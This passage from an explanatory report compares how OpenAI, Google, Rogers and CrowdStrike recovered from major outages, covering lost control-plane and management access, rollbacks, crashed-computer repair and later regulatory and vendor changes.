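The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after OpenAI found the cause. Engineers had meanwhile moved some traffic to healthy clusters. Recovery was immediate once they regained access to a control plane, so they probably spent most of the 80 minutes trying to regain it. In some clusters, many services then tried to download what they needed at the same time, which caused a second overload, and engineers had to intervene manually.

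| Pacific time | Google, 2 June 2019 | OpenAI, 11 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful change begins | 11:45 a.m. | 2:51 p.m. |
| First alert | 11:47 a.m. | 3:13 p.m. |
| Cause identified | 1:01 p.m. | 3:16 p.m. |
| First recovery | 3:19 p.m. | 4:36 p.m. |
| Full recovery | 4:10 p.m. | 7:38 p.m. |
| From cause to first recovery | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 20 min |
| From cause to full recovery | 3 h 9 min | 4 h 22 min |

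OpenAI found the cause much faster than Google but took longer to repair everything. Even instant diagnosis would have saved OpenAI only 25 minutes out of nearly five hours.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

OpenAI's telemetry service was still producing load while engineers tried to remove the service. In other outages, the load continues after its original cause is gone, so a rollback doesn't stop it. Researchers call these outages metastable failures.

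In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. Any request that goes unanswered for four steps is sent again. The server recovers from a brief surge in demand, but a longer surge leaves so many repeated requests waiting that the server spends its time answering duplicates. The backlog keeps growing even after new demand returns to 30.

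Published incident reports show that only drastic measures, such as restarting the system or cutting off communication, stop a failure of this kind once it has started. OpenAI's block on its administrative functions was one such measure. In the retry case, Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that having the server handle original requests before repeated ones was a gentler remedy. Making senders wait longer before each retry also worked but slowed responses.

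Kubernetes likewise has a feature, API Priority and Fairness, that lets a company rank commands from administrators above queries from programs, as the engineer at ahmet.im does. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI was using it or whether it would have been enough. In 2019 Google lowered the priority of less important traffic by hand, but congestion was already slowing its engineers down. Reserved capacity helps most if it is in place before the overload begins.

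### What Google promised and what happened later

Google halted the maintenance automation and promised not to restart it until the automation could no longer stop jobs at several sites at once. Its cluster managers would also reject such requests from any source. Google would store configurations permanently at each site and make the network run longer without its control plane. It also promised to test its emergency tools, including those for informing customers, against network failures of this kind.

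Google has not published ongoing updates on whether it completed this work, as btw.media noted in a review of the company's outages. Later incidents provide some indirect evidence.

The most encouraging incident occurred in July 2025, when a technician in one of Google's eastern US regions disconnected the wrong network switch. According to Google's report, reproduced in Pingoru's *We are investigating elevated error rates with multiple products in us-east1* (2025), staff had already taken the spare switch out of use, so the mistake split the network's control plane. Monitoring raised an alert at 7:06 a.m., but customers noticed nothing until 7:50. By then the network had run in this condition for at least 44 minutes, compared with a few minutes in 2019.

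This is what one would expect if Google had kept its promise, though the failures differed, since in 2019 the automation had stopped every control job at several locations. The 2025 incident also showed the limits of running without a control plane. At 7:50 the network's layout changed, its stored map became outdated, and traffic crowded onto too few links. Engineers moved traffic away, which helped most services, but technicians did not reconnect the switch until 9:47, more than two hours after Google had found the cause.

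The evidence on customer communication is worse. In June 2025 a faulty policy crashed the software that checks requests to Google's services around the world. Google posted its first public notice about an hour later because the outage had also taken down its status page, according to the company's report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Google had promised in 2019 to prepare its communication tools for network failures. The 2025 outage was a software failure, but it again left customers short of information.

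Overload also slowed that recovery. Google had switched off the faulty part of the software everywhere within 40 minutes. But in its larger regions, the restarting programs all read from the same database at once and overloaded it. Engineers had to slow the restarts down, and one region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover.

In August 2026, maintenance on fibre-optic cables in Oregon again congested Google's network. Google Cloud (2026) reported that automatic rerouting had failed and that the disruption lasted two hours and 22 minutes. Engineers moved traffic out of the region and restored the missing capacity. Google did not mention any difficulty using its repair tools. The tools may have improved since 2019, but an omission from a public report is weak evidence of that.

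### What OpenAI promised and what happened later

OpenAI admitted in 2024 that it had no way to guarantee access to the API servers when the rest of a cluster was overloading them. It promised break-glass access that would work "in any circumstances", and a staged rollout for all changes to infrastructure settings, with monitoring of the clusters as well as the services on them. It also promised to make running programs less dependent on the control plane, test its rollback systems by deliberately releasing bad changes, and practise replacing whole clusters quickly.

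Six months later, OpenAI's engineers again lacked emergency access to affected machines. On the night of 9 June 2025, a scheduled daily operating system update restarted a networking program on many of the machines that run OpenAI's models, leaving those machines with no network routes. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed, and full recovery took more than 15 hours. OpenAI reported that the "absence of break-glass tooling" to reconnect the machines had lengthened the outage. Engineers had to reinstall affected machines from a stored image.

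OpenAI may have kept its 2024 promise of emergency access, since that promise covered the API servers and these machines had lost their network instead. But it had not applied the lesson to network loss, the next most obvious case. An automatic update that disconnects many machines in one night is also hard to reconcile with a staged rollout for all infrastructure changes. OpenAI afterwards switched off automatic daily updates on these machines.

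On 2 June 2026 a new configuration caused an internal service to connect repeatedly to a widely shared system, which used up capacity and disrupted ChatGPT logins. This time engineers were able to disable the configuration and redirect traffic, and everything was working again after two and a quarter hours. OpenAI (2026) promised better validation and "canary" releases, the first step of a staged rollout, as it had after the telemetry outage 18 months earlier. The repeated promise suggests that its staged rollouts did not yet cover every risky change. Engineers apparently did not need to reach an overloaded API server, so the incident did not test whether they now could.

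### A rollback that automation undid

In a different incident at OpenAI, on 25 July 2026, a configuration update changed how requests reached an internal service and was incompatible with the version of the service then running. The service could no longer retrieve users' data, so some people could not log in to ChatGPT or use other products. The problem began at about 1:59 a.m. Pacific time, and engineers ended it by about 2:50 by rolling back the configuration.

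At 4:24 the same errors returned. OpenAI (2026) explained that a bug in its deployment system had prevented the faulty configuration from being properly blocked, and an automated deployment had then applied it again. Engineers repeated the rollback, set the correct block, and restored service by 4:58. They later removed the configuration altogether and fixed the bug. OpenAI also promised to ensure that blocks apply to the correct components, which suggests that the first block had covered the wrong one.

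Automated deployment systems commonly work from a record of which version should be running. If engineers restore the old version on the live system but don't update the record, the next automated run installs the new version again. To make a rollback last, engineers have to correct the record or stop the automation. In 2019, Google stopped its maintenance program before beginning to restart the control plane. Otherwise, the program might have shut down the jobs that engineers had just restored.

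OpenAI's services ran for 94 minutes between the two disruptions. An engineer who watched them for an hour after the first rollback would have had good reason to think the incident was over.

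## Rogers in 2022: losing the management network and staff phones

In July 2022, a faulty change shut down the national network of Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies. It also cut off the links engineers used to inspect the equipment and the phones they used to call one another. Having lost most of their means of identifying which change to undo, the engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. By comparison, OpenAI's engineers found the cause of their 2024 outage three minutes after the first alerts.

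The fullest public account is *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the consultancy Xona Partners wrote for Canada's telecoms regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC). The published version omits many confidential details, including much of the timeline.

### How a deleted filter stopped the whole network

Early on 8 July, Rogers staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which link customers' local connections to the core of the network. Those routers then sent the core routers more routing information than they could hold, and the core routers crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and Rogers took about 26 hours to restore it.

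Mobile and fixed-line traffic shared one core, so mobile phones, home internet and landlines failed together. Xona Partners did not consider the shared core a design flaw, since many large operators use one to balance cost against performance. It did fault Rogers for not limiting how many routes the core routers would accept, because a limit could have prevented the crash.

The deletion of the routing filter was part of the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had rated the first change "High" risk and later ones "Medium". Its scoring formula gave credit for earlier successes, and the deletion was rated "Low", so staff did not need laboratory tests or senior approval. The earlier successes were weak evidence that the deletion was safe, because deleting a routing filter is dangerous even when previous changes have gone smoothly.

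| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:43 a.m., 8 July | Staff delete the filter from the first router |
| 4:58 a.m. | The core routers can no longer carry traffic |
| 5:30 a.m. | The incident manager starts a conference call |
| 6:00 a.m. | Rogers's technology chief warns two rival operators of possible cyberattacks |
| About 7 a.m. | Staff reach the network operations centre |
| 8:39 a.m. | Rogers notifies the companies that run the 9-1-1 emergency networks |
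| About 9:45 a.m. | Rogers sends other operators' SIM cards to remote sites |
| About 7 p.m. | Engineers identify the cause |
| 8:32 p.m. | Some subscribers have service again |
| 7:00 a.m., 9 July | Rogers has restored service |

### A management network that depended on the core

Rogers' management network ran over the core that had crashed, so employees working remotely could not reach it. The network operations centre, where staff monitor the network and direct repairs, had no backup line from another company, and neither did other critical sites.

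Rogers therefore had to send people to the equipment. Xona Partners could not establish when they arrived at sites other than the operations centre, but it found that Rogers took nearly five hours to send SIM cards to the remote sites, which it considered slow for such a serious outage. It recommended keeping staff close to any remote site that the whole network depends on.

Xona Partners concluded from the missing backup lines that Rogers had not thoroughly practised its disaster plan. Its drills before the outage had not revealed that the operations centre would be cut off or that staff would be unable to call one another, and a drill can easily miss both problems if everyone's phone still works.

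### Staff who could not call one another

Most Rogers employees used Rogers for their own mobile and internet service. The company correctly gave the outage its highest severity rating, which requires a fully staffed "war room" and help from outside specialists. But many of the people it needed to contact had no working phone.

A few employees already had SIM cards from other operators. Rogers got more and had them delivered by hand to its sites so that staff could talk to the war room. Late that evening, it was still sending people out to fetch what it needed for the repair.

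One engineer with a working connection can often roll back a change alone. At Rogers, the person beside a router might not have known what was wrong with it, and the specialist who could interpret its messages might have been in another city. During Facebook's 2021 outage, employees could use FaceTime and Discord because their phones and home internet still worked. Rogers employees without another operator's service had no connection for such apps.

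The loss of communications also delayed warnings to the companies that run the 9-1-1 networks. Rogers took almost four hours to notify them, and explained that its operations centre had no connectivity. Xona Partners replied that Rogers could have given the job to someone elsewhere. The technology chief's early contact with the rival operators supports this, since it shows that at least one senior manager could reach people outside the company.

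Many Rogers customers could not call 9-1-1 during the outage. Rogers's radio masts were still working, so most phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to another operator's network. Removing the SIM card could have let a phone use another network for an emergency call, but Rogers did not tell customers this at the time.

### Not knowing which change to undo

Rogers staff could not at first read the failed routers' error logs, which would normally help engineers work out why a machine crashed. The technology chief's warning about cyberattacks, more than an hour after the deletion, suggests that the company was still considering sabotage.

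Staff had also made several changes during the same maintenance window, the overnight period when operators do risky work because few customers are online. The incident team narrowed the possible causes to two planned changes, each described in a change ticket. Staff had marked one ticket "Completed – No Issues" before starting the other change.

The team first focused on rolling back one of the two changes. The published report withholds which one, but it was probably the wrong one, because Xona Partners found that the number of changes had contributed to a misdiagnosis in the first hours. Technicians focused on the core routers, which had crashed, while the fault was in the distribution routers that were flooding them.

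Google's rule of rolling back first and investigating later works well when engineers know which change to suspect and can reverse it in minutes. If they suspect two changes, they can reverse both. Following the rule is much harder when each attempt may require a visit to the equipment. Crashed routers may also stay down after engineers reverse the faulty change, which can mislead them into thinking they reversed the wrong one.

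Rogers used one manufacturer's routers in the core and another's for distribution. RCR Wireless reported that McKenzie, a Rogers executive, told a parliamentary committee that the two makes had reacted unpredictably because they implemented networking standards differently. Xona Partners denied that the equipment was incompatible. It described the combination as common and well documented, though engineers need to know both makes to find faults. The manufacturers' specialists might have helped, but they were not actively involved in the early stages.

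Losing access therefore lengthened the diagnosis as well as the repair, because Rogers staff had to reach their equipment to learn what the mistake was. Xona Partners did not estimate how much time an independent management network would have saved, but it would probably have been several hours. Engineers could have read the logs and compared both types of router without travelling, although they would still have had to choose between the two tickets.

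### Twelve more hours to restore service

Some customers had service again about an hour and a half after engineers found the cause, but full restoration took about 12 hours. According to RCR Wireless, staff had to disconnect the equipment causing the trouble and redirect traffic before they could restore service. Because they did this first, restoring the deleted filter would not have been enough by itself, or at least would not have been the quickest way to start.

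Rogers started with its central and eastern regions and gave priority to mobile service, partly so that as many people as possible could call 9-1-1. It let phones register with the network gradually to prevent an overload. Rogers had learned to do this from an outage in April 2021, and Xona Partners credited the precaution with making the 2022 recovery smoother.

After its 2021 outage, Rogers had strengthened its mobile network and improved its procedures, but Xona Partners found that it had not fully extended this work to the shared core.

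### What Rogers changed

Rogers set limits to stop routing information from overwhelming its routers again. It also made several changes that would help engineers recover from a different fault:

- It built a separate management network with its own core. At some locations, engineers can also reach the routers' maintenance ports over other companies' lines.
- It connected its operations centre and other critical sites to the internet through other providers.
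- It gave other operators' SIM cards to everyone on its incident response and crisis management teams.
- It introduced automatic rollback on the core routers for changes that fail, and tools to help staff judge when a rollback is necessary.
- It adopted a new risk formula, which would have rated the 2022 deletion "High", and a system that hides unimportant alarms.

Xona Partners judged the measures satisfactory overall, but automatic rollback was incomplete. Before the outage, Rogers had not set up its routers to use confirmed commits, which undo a change if the engineer loses contact. Xona Partners was unsure whether confirmed commits would have helped with the distribution routers. If they had worked, the routers would have reverted the change without anyone having to diagnose the fault first. The report listed confirmed commits as still "under investigation" at Rogers.

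Rogers also decided to spend C$261 million on a separate core for its mobile network. This protects customers from losing mobile and fixed service together, and could leave staff with either working phones or working fixed lines during a failure. Xona Partners pointed out that the separation helps only if Rogers does not make the same faulty change to both cores at once.

In *Telecom* (2024), a letter to Rogers, the regulator, the CRTC, accepted that the company had addressed the cause of the outage. Rogers confirmed in July 2025, and again in July 2026, that it had fully carried out Xona Partners' recommendations, according to *General Information*, the CRTC's public file on the outage. The recommendations addressed to Rogers covered matters such as testing, drills and emergency calls, but not automatic rollback after lost access, so the confirmations do not show whether Rogers ever introduced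 it.

Splitting the core has taken longer. In *Telecom*, another letter from the regulator, Baggley (2025) noted that the work would continue into 2026 and asked for a progress report by July. Rogers replied on the due date, but the summary in the public file does not state that the split is complete.

### Whether regulators require independent access

Xona Partners advised all operators to separate the management network from the one that carries customers' data, physically and in its configuration. It also recommended backup lines and SIM cards from other companies, fewer changes in each maintenance window, automatic rollback, and realistic drills. It suggested satellite links as another way to reach equipment.

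Canada had not made this advice compulsory by late August 2026. The CRTC (2025) opened a consultation on which measures should be mandatory, covering all the main recommendations from the Rogers report. It also included an industry advisory committee's proposal that operators should have out-of-band access to all core equipment "where appropriate". Eight months later, Omar (2026), in *Telecom*, was still collecting evidence for the regulator, including on the use of satellites for out-of-band access. The CRTC already requires operators to report major outages promptly, but this does not help engineers reach a router.

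Build Nova Scotia, a provincial agency, asked the CRTC to make every design measure on the list mandatory, including a separate management network. The Canadian Telecommunications Association (2026), which represents operators, opposed broad technical mandates. It argued there was no evidence of a systemic problem and that competition already gives companies strong reasons to invest in reliability. It added that a new law, Bill C-8, lets the government order specific measures if a serious risk emerges.

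The association has a good case against identical rules for every network. The operator Eastlink told the CRTC that building a second road and line of poles to some remote communities could make service there too expensive to provide. This concern applies less to management access, because engineers' commands need far less capacity than customers' traffic, and a satellite link or another operator's mobile service may be enough to carry them. Competition gave Rogers a strong reason to avoid a national outage in 2022, yet the company had not bought backup lines for its operations centre.

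Britain comes closer to requiring companies to separate their management traffic. *Network and Service Resilience Guidance for Communications Providers* (2024), from the communications regulator Ofcom, warns that a remote change can disconnect the management traffic needed to correct it. Engineers might then need days to visit all the affected sites. Ofcom expects companies at least to keep management traffic logically separate from customers' traffic, but separate channels on the same equipment can still fail together. For a physically separate network, Ofcom expects them only to "consider whether it is appropriate".

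The guidance has some legal force because Ofcom starts from it when investigating whether a company has met its security duties. A company may choose another approach if it can explain why. Ofcom issued a new version in June 2026. The Canadian Telecommunications Association cited that version in support of flexible rules because Ofcom accepts in it that different designs can be equally resilient.

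Elsewhere, regulators mostly leave such choices to the industry, according to a study by the consultancy Gartner that the association cited. The study covered Canada and nine other jurisdictions, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Australia.

A rule requiring a second network would still need to specify how operators test it. Facebook had out-of-band access in 2021 but lost it when its main network failed. An operator can check whether its emergency connection would survive an outage by cutting a test site off from the core and asking engineers to repair a router there, using only that connection and phones on another company's network.

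## CrowdStrike in 2024: a fix that crashed computers could not receive

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, replaced its faulty file 78 minutes after releasing it on 19 July 2024, whereas Rogers' engineers had spent 14 hours working out which change to undo. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online*. The faulty file was still on the computers' disks, and many computers crashed again at every restart before they could download the corrected version. Technicians had to repair computers one at a time at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres.

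### A check that needed a 21st value

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a computer for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can observe every program that starts and every file that changes. A fault in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, but a fault in the kernel can stop the whole computer, leaving a blue error screen.

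CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor and separately sends out "channel files", which describe suspicious behaviour the sensor should look for. Channel File 291 covers the misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch inside the sensor. The definition of a named-pipe check listed 21 input fields, but the code that ran the check supplied only 20 values. Earlier versions of the file accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. The 19 July version required a comparison with the 21st value. The sensor read whatever was in memory just after the 20th value, treated it as an address and tried to read from there. The address was invalid, so Windows crashed.

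CrowdStrike's program for checking channel files before release missed the error because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike had stress-tested this type of check in March, and four releases since then had caused no trouble. It relied on that record when it released the July file, much as Rogers had lowered the risk rating of its filter deletion because of earlier successes.

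### Reverted in 78 minutes, repaired over ten days

The faulty file went out at 04:09 UTC, and CrowdStrike replaced it at 05:27. The replacement prevented further damage because any computer that had been off or disconnected during those 78 minutes received the good version when it next connected. Derrick Arias, who runs the computer systems of Sunny Isles Beach, a small city in Florida, recounts in *Local CIO* that he had to repair the night-shift police officers' laptops that morning, while the day shift's laptops had been switched off and worked normally.

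The replacement did not help computers that had already crashed until they could download it. The dates in the table come from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

| Event | Time since release |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike replaces the faulty file | 1 h 18 min |
| CrowdStrike introduces an automated repair | About 3 days |
| More than 97% of Windows sensors are online | 5 days 20 h |
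| About 99% of Windows sensors are online | 10 days 20 h |

CrowdStrike took the last measurement at 5 p.m. Pacific time on 29 July. Reaching 99% took 200 times as long as replacing the file, with both times counted from the release.

The percentages compare all Windows sensors online with the number online before the update, including those on the many computers that never crashed. If a quarter of the computers had crashed, 97% overall could mean that 12% of the crashed computers were still down. However, the number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the repairs may have been practically complete some time before 29 July.

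### A race at every restart

CrowdStrike loads the sensor's kernel component early in startup so that it can catch malicious software that launches before ordinary programs. This precaution trapped the crashed computers in a loop:

1. The computer started, and the sensor loaded the faulty file from the disk.
2. A program used a named pipe, and the sensor ran the new check.
3. Windows crashed and the computer restarted, with the faulty file still on its disk.

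The sensor needed a network connection to download the corrected file, but Windows often crashed before the computer could connect. The rollback failed on these computers even though the file was ready and both the internet and CrowdStrike's servers were working.

Some computers connected in time. One successful download was enough, since the sensor used the corrected file even if the faulty one was still in the same folder. CrowdStrike's first-day alert, *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), therefore advised customers to restart the computer first, preferably with a network cable attached. A computer connects much faster by cable than by Wi-Fi, which gave the download a better chance of finishing before the crash.

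Fung's *Recovering from the global tech outage could be a long, arduous process* reports that Microsoft heard from customers who had needed as many as 15 restarts. Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* told users to restart up to 15 or 20 times. A computer that then stayed online for more than 15 minutes had probably received the fix.

Restarting a computer repeatedly makes sense if each restart has an independent chance of success. Fifteen restarts would rescue 79% of computers if each restart had a 10% chance of working, but only 14% if each had a 1% chance. But the restarts are probably not independent. If a computer's Wi-Fi always connects a few seconds after the crash, every restart would fail.

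### Deleting the file by hand

If restarting failed, someone had to delete the file. Windows has a Safe Mode, which starts the computer with only the most basic components and leaves out the CrowdStrike sensor. The procedure in Microsoft's *KB5042421* was roughly this:

1. Hold the power button for ten seconds, then switch the computer on again.
2. Open the recovery menu, choose Safe Mode and restart.
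3. Enter the disk's recovery key if the computer requests it.
4. Log in and go to the folder that holds CrowdStrike's files.
5. Delete every file whose name begins with "C-00000291" and ends in ".sys".
6. Restart normally.

With the faulty file gone, the computer could stay on and the sensor could download the corrected version. Microsoft also suggested System Restore, which returns Windows to an earlier saved state. That took up to 15 minutes and could require the same recovery key.

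None of these steps is difficult for a technician, but somebody had to carry them out at the computer. Many employees were working from home, so support staff had to talk them through the procedure by telephone, and CrowdStrike made a video for them to follow. Fung also pointed to machines in remote places, some without a monitor or keyboard because people rarely need to operate them.

Manual repair also gave criminals an opportunity. They set up fake CrowdStrike websites and circulated a false recovery manual that installed data-stealing software, so administrators in a hurry also had to check that instructions were genuine. In *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024), the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that helps American state and local governments, warned its members against unverified workarounds.

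### Encrypted disks and missing keys

Many organisations protect their computers with BitLocker, a Windows feature that encrypts the disk so that a thief cannot read it. During a normal start, a security chip typically unlocks the disk automatically. Starting the computer through the recovery menu can trigger a request for a 48-digit recovery key, because a thief might use that menu to get at the files. Technicians repairing the crashed computers faced the same check, so they needed the key too.

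Organisations usually store these keys centrally, and the central store could be on a Windows server running the same CrowdStrike sensor. Ira Bailey, a security researcher quoted by Fung, thought that most companies' keys were probably on a server "that is currently booting over and over". Technicians then needed a key from the server to repair the laptops, but the server itself needed repair. If the server's disk was also encrypted and the only copy of its key was on that disk, they could not use the key to unlock it.

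Andrew Costis of the security company AttackIQ expected some organisations to have to rebuild systems or restore them from backups, according to The Record's *IT teams scramble to recover from CrowdStrike incident*. In the same article, Jake Williams, a former US National Security Agency hacker, said many organisations had not kept track of their keys.

Bailey and Costis estimated on the day of the outage what was likely to happen. Later reports confirm the problem but do not quantify it. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported the following week that the outage had made some organisations' keys hard to get. Researchers quoted in University of Adelaide's *University mobilises CrowdStrike solution* (2024) found that many administrators could not access theirs.

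An organisation could avoid the loop by keeping the keys somewhere that did not depend on the crashed servers. Microsoft told employees to log in to their work accounts from a phone and read the key there, which worked if their employer had saved the keys in Microsoft's cloud. Stanford had a similar self-service page.

Technicians could also enter Safe Mode without the BitLocker recovery key. CrowdStrike published the method on 20 July, after versions had spread on social media, and called it experimental. A technician opened a command prompt from the recovery menu, skipped the requests for a key and changed the setting that determines how Windows starts, which is stored outside the encrypted part of the disk. At the next start, the security chip unlocked the disk as usual and Windows opened in Safe Mode. Pascal Gujer, a security researcher who tested the method, told TechTarget that it left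 the encryption intact because the technician only had to switch on Safe Mode, not decrypt the disk. Safe Mode still required a login, which kept the computer secure. The technician also needed the BitLocker PIN if the owner had set one.

The workaround required an administrator's password for that particular computer instead of a recovery key. On some of the computers in Sunny Isles Beach, the administrator account was disabled, so Arias had to leave them for later. When one police laptop required a recovery key, he and his colleague gave the officer a spare laptop.

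### Getting at the disk from outside

Cloud servers were easier to repair in one respect, because a customer can detach a virtual server's disk and attach it to another server without starting the broken one. CrowdStrike's first alert told customers to do this, back up the disk as a precaution, delete the bad file and move the disk back. The crashed server didn't have to download the fix before crashing again, and nobody had to visit it.

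Customers could also restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the disk, from before 04:09. This rolled back the whole machine but lost any data written to the disk since then. By early 20 July, CrowdStrike also linked to an automated recovery procedure for servers in Google's cloud.

For a physical computer, the closest equivalent was a USB drive with a small separate copy of Windows. Technicians could start the computer from the drive and leave the broken installation alone until they had removed the file. Microsoft released a tool for making these drives, and CrowdStrike (2024) published its own on 22 July. Each company offered two versions:

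- One version deleted the file automatically but needed the recovery key if BitLocker had encrypted the disk.
- The other switched the computer to Safe Mode, usually without the key, but an administrator then had to log in.

The USB drives saved typing and reduced mistakes, but somebody still had to carry them from desk to desk. CrowdStrike said that organisations already able to start their computers over the local network could distribute the same repair that way. Microsoft suggested that organisations that block USB drives for security might do better to reinstall the affected computers remotely.

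### The automated repair of 22 July

CrowdStrike's servers can instruct the sensor to quarantine a malicious file, moving it to where it can do no harm. CrowdStrike added the faulty version of Channel File 291 to its list of known bad files, so that any crashing computer that managed to contact the company would receive an instruction to quarantine the file.

The computer still had to connect before it crashed, but each restart seems to have had a better chance of working, probably because a short instruction arrives sooner than a replacement file. CIS passed on CrowdStrike's advice that the repair might take two or three restarts, whereas some customers had earlier reported needing as many as 15. CrowdStrike again recommended using a network cable.

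The company introduced the method on 22 July and applied it across its main American and European systems the next day. Customers on its separate government systems had to request it. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted by Fung, had written on the first day, "You can't automate that". He was right about the repairs available then, but the later method automated some of the work.

It is hard to tell how much the automated repair contributed. More than 97% of sensors were online by the evening of 24 July, but by then technicians had been repairing computers by hand for over five days. The sensor had the quarantine function before the outage. If CrowdStrike had prepared and tested this use in advance, customers could have avoided some of the manual work of the first three days.

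### How long the manual repairs took

The time needed to repair many computers by hand is

time = number of computers × time for each ÷ number of technicians

Suppose a company has 1,000 crashed computers, each repair takes 15 minutes, and ten technicians share the work. They need 1,000 × 15 ÷ 10 = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours. If they work eight-hour shifts, they finish one hour into the fourth day. This estimate leaves out travel, searches for recovery keys and repairs that fail the first time.

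The formula does not include the 78 minutes CrowdStrike took to revert the update. With a faster revert, fewer computers would have crashed, but each one that did would have taken just as long to repair.

An employee of a New York hedge fund told The Record that each computer took him about 10 to 15 minutes to repair. He had repaired 50 by Friday afternoon, and his team had thousands to do. At 15 minutes each, repairing all 8.5 million computers by hand would have taken about 2.1 million hours. The actual total was presumably lower, since some computers recovered after restarts and administrators could repair cloud servers with scripts.

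Small organisations with their computers in one place could finish quickly. Arias reached his office at 3:30 a.m., two hours after CrowdStrike had replaced the file. The city had more than 300 computers, and all its own systems were working by 8:45. For much of that time only he and one colleague made the repairs, because the rest of his staff were asleep and missed his group chat messages. He decided to introduce a phone tree, in which each person who is called has to call others.

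The engineering college at the University of Illinois had 2,500 crashed computers. Its IT manager told IT Brew's *How did CrowdStrike’s outage impact IT teams?* (2025) that the team needed time at first to get organised. Oklahoma's state government restored 819 servers within 24 hours and 10,000 other computers by the end of that week, according to Route Fifty's *What states learned from the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). It repaired the servers first, which makes sense because many other computers depend on them.

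Delta Air Lines had a much worse recovery. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that staff had to reset 40,000 servers manually and that the outage cost the airline $500 million in five days, according to OPB's *Delta’s CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024). At 15 minutes per server, the resets would take 10,000 hours of work, or 25 hours for a team of 400.

Delta said that after repairing its servers, its applications needed time to synchronise with one another, and that the system for matching crews to flights needed the most time and manual help. The airline had enough pilots and flight attendants, but it had trouble getting them to the right aircraft. Each cancelled flight can leave a crew in the wrong city for its next flight, so the data that the system has to reconcile keeps changing.

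Delta cancelled more than 7,000 flights and returned to normal on 25 July, Fortune (2024) reported, four days after most other large American airlines had nearly recovered. Bastian attributed the slower recovery to Delta's unusually heavy use of both CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The crew system probably explains more of the difference, because Delta identified it as the slowest part of the recovery. Deleting the faulty file faster would have let Delta start restoring the crew system sooner, but the restoration would have taken just as long.

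### What CrowdStrike changed

Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to channel files, so a customer running an older version could receive the faulty file at the same time as everyone else.

CrowdStrike paused channel file updates after the outage and resumed them on 7 August with a staged rollout. It now tries each update on its own computers, then sends it to customers who have chosen early access, and then to the rest in phases, checking for crashes and other problems between stages. This should work well against a fault like the one on 19 July, because the crashes began almost at once. OpenAI's monitoring program, by contrast, took about 20 minutes to cause visible harm, so a hurried rollout of a change like that could reach the next stage before the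 harm appeared.

Customers can also pause channel files altogether, though CIS warned that the sensor becomes less effective over time without them. According to IT Brew, customers can set different update schedules for test machines and other computers, and can keep a computer on a particular version of the content. Delaying updates gives an organisation more time to learn of a fault from other customers, but leaves it without protection against new attacks for longer.

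CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the sensor from reading beyond the end of the list. These repairs deal with one kind of error, while Sensor Self-Recovery offers more general protection. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later*, it detects crash loops and automatically puts the computer into Safe Mode.

In 2024 this would have saved technicians from having to start each computer in Safe Mode, and it would not have depended on the computer downloading the fix before it crashed. It can help only if the part of the sensor that detects the loop still works when another part is crashing Windows. The computer also has to leave Safe Mode before its user can work normally, whereas some other systems automatically start their previous version after a failed update.

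### Quick Machine Recovery

Microsoft responded to the outage with Quick Machine Recovery, which looks online for a fix when Windows cannot start. It runs in the Windows recovery environment, a small separate system on the computer's disk that also provides the recovery menu. In 2024, a crashed computer could stay at that menu until a technician came. The recovery environment does not load the CrowdStrike sensor, so the faulty file could not have crashed it, and the computer would have had time to connect to the internet.

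According to Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows*, after several failed starts, the computer enters the recovery environment, connects to the internet and checks Microsoft's servers for a fix. If there is one, the computer installs it and restarts. If the computer still fails to start, it returns to the recovery environment and repeats the process, according to Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery*.

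People have to produce a fix before computers can receive it. Ameser (2025) explained in *Get started with quick machine recovery in Windows* that Microsoft would examine crash reports from affected computers, and a response team would then write and test a fix. Microsoft planned to distribute it through Windows Update, its normal channel for updates.

Microsoft announced the feature in November 2024, began public testing in March 2025, and later made it generally available on recent versions of Windows 11. By 2026 it was on by default for home computers and for professional editions that no organisation manages. On computers that an organisation manages, it stays off unless an administrator turns it on. CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, so these include many of the computers most exposed to a repeat of the 2024 crashes.

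Microsoft has been making that easier through Windows Autopatch, its service for managing updates across an organisation. Autopatch can distribute fixes for startup failures caused by other companies' kernel software, which would include a fault like CrowdStrike's. According to Microsoft's *MC1465692*, administrators were to get controls for approving these fixes between 1 September and 15 October 2026. An organisation that requires manual approval should make sure its administrators can still give it when their own computers have crashed.

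The main limitation of Quick Machine Recovery is that Microsoft has to supply the fix. Miller (2025) pointed out in *Windows Quick Machine Recovery Could Alleviate Future CrowdStrike-Style Outages* that the feature does not roll a computer back to an earlier state. When another company's software causes the crash, Microsoft has to find out what went wrong and publish its own fix, even if that company has already corrected its file.

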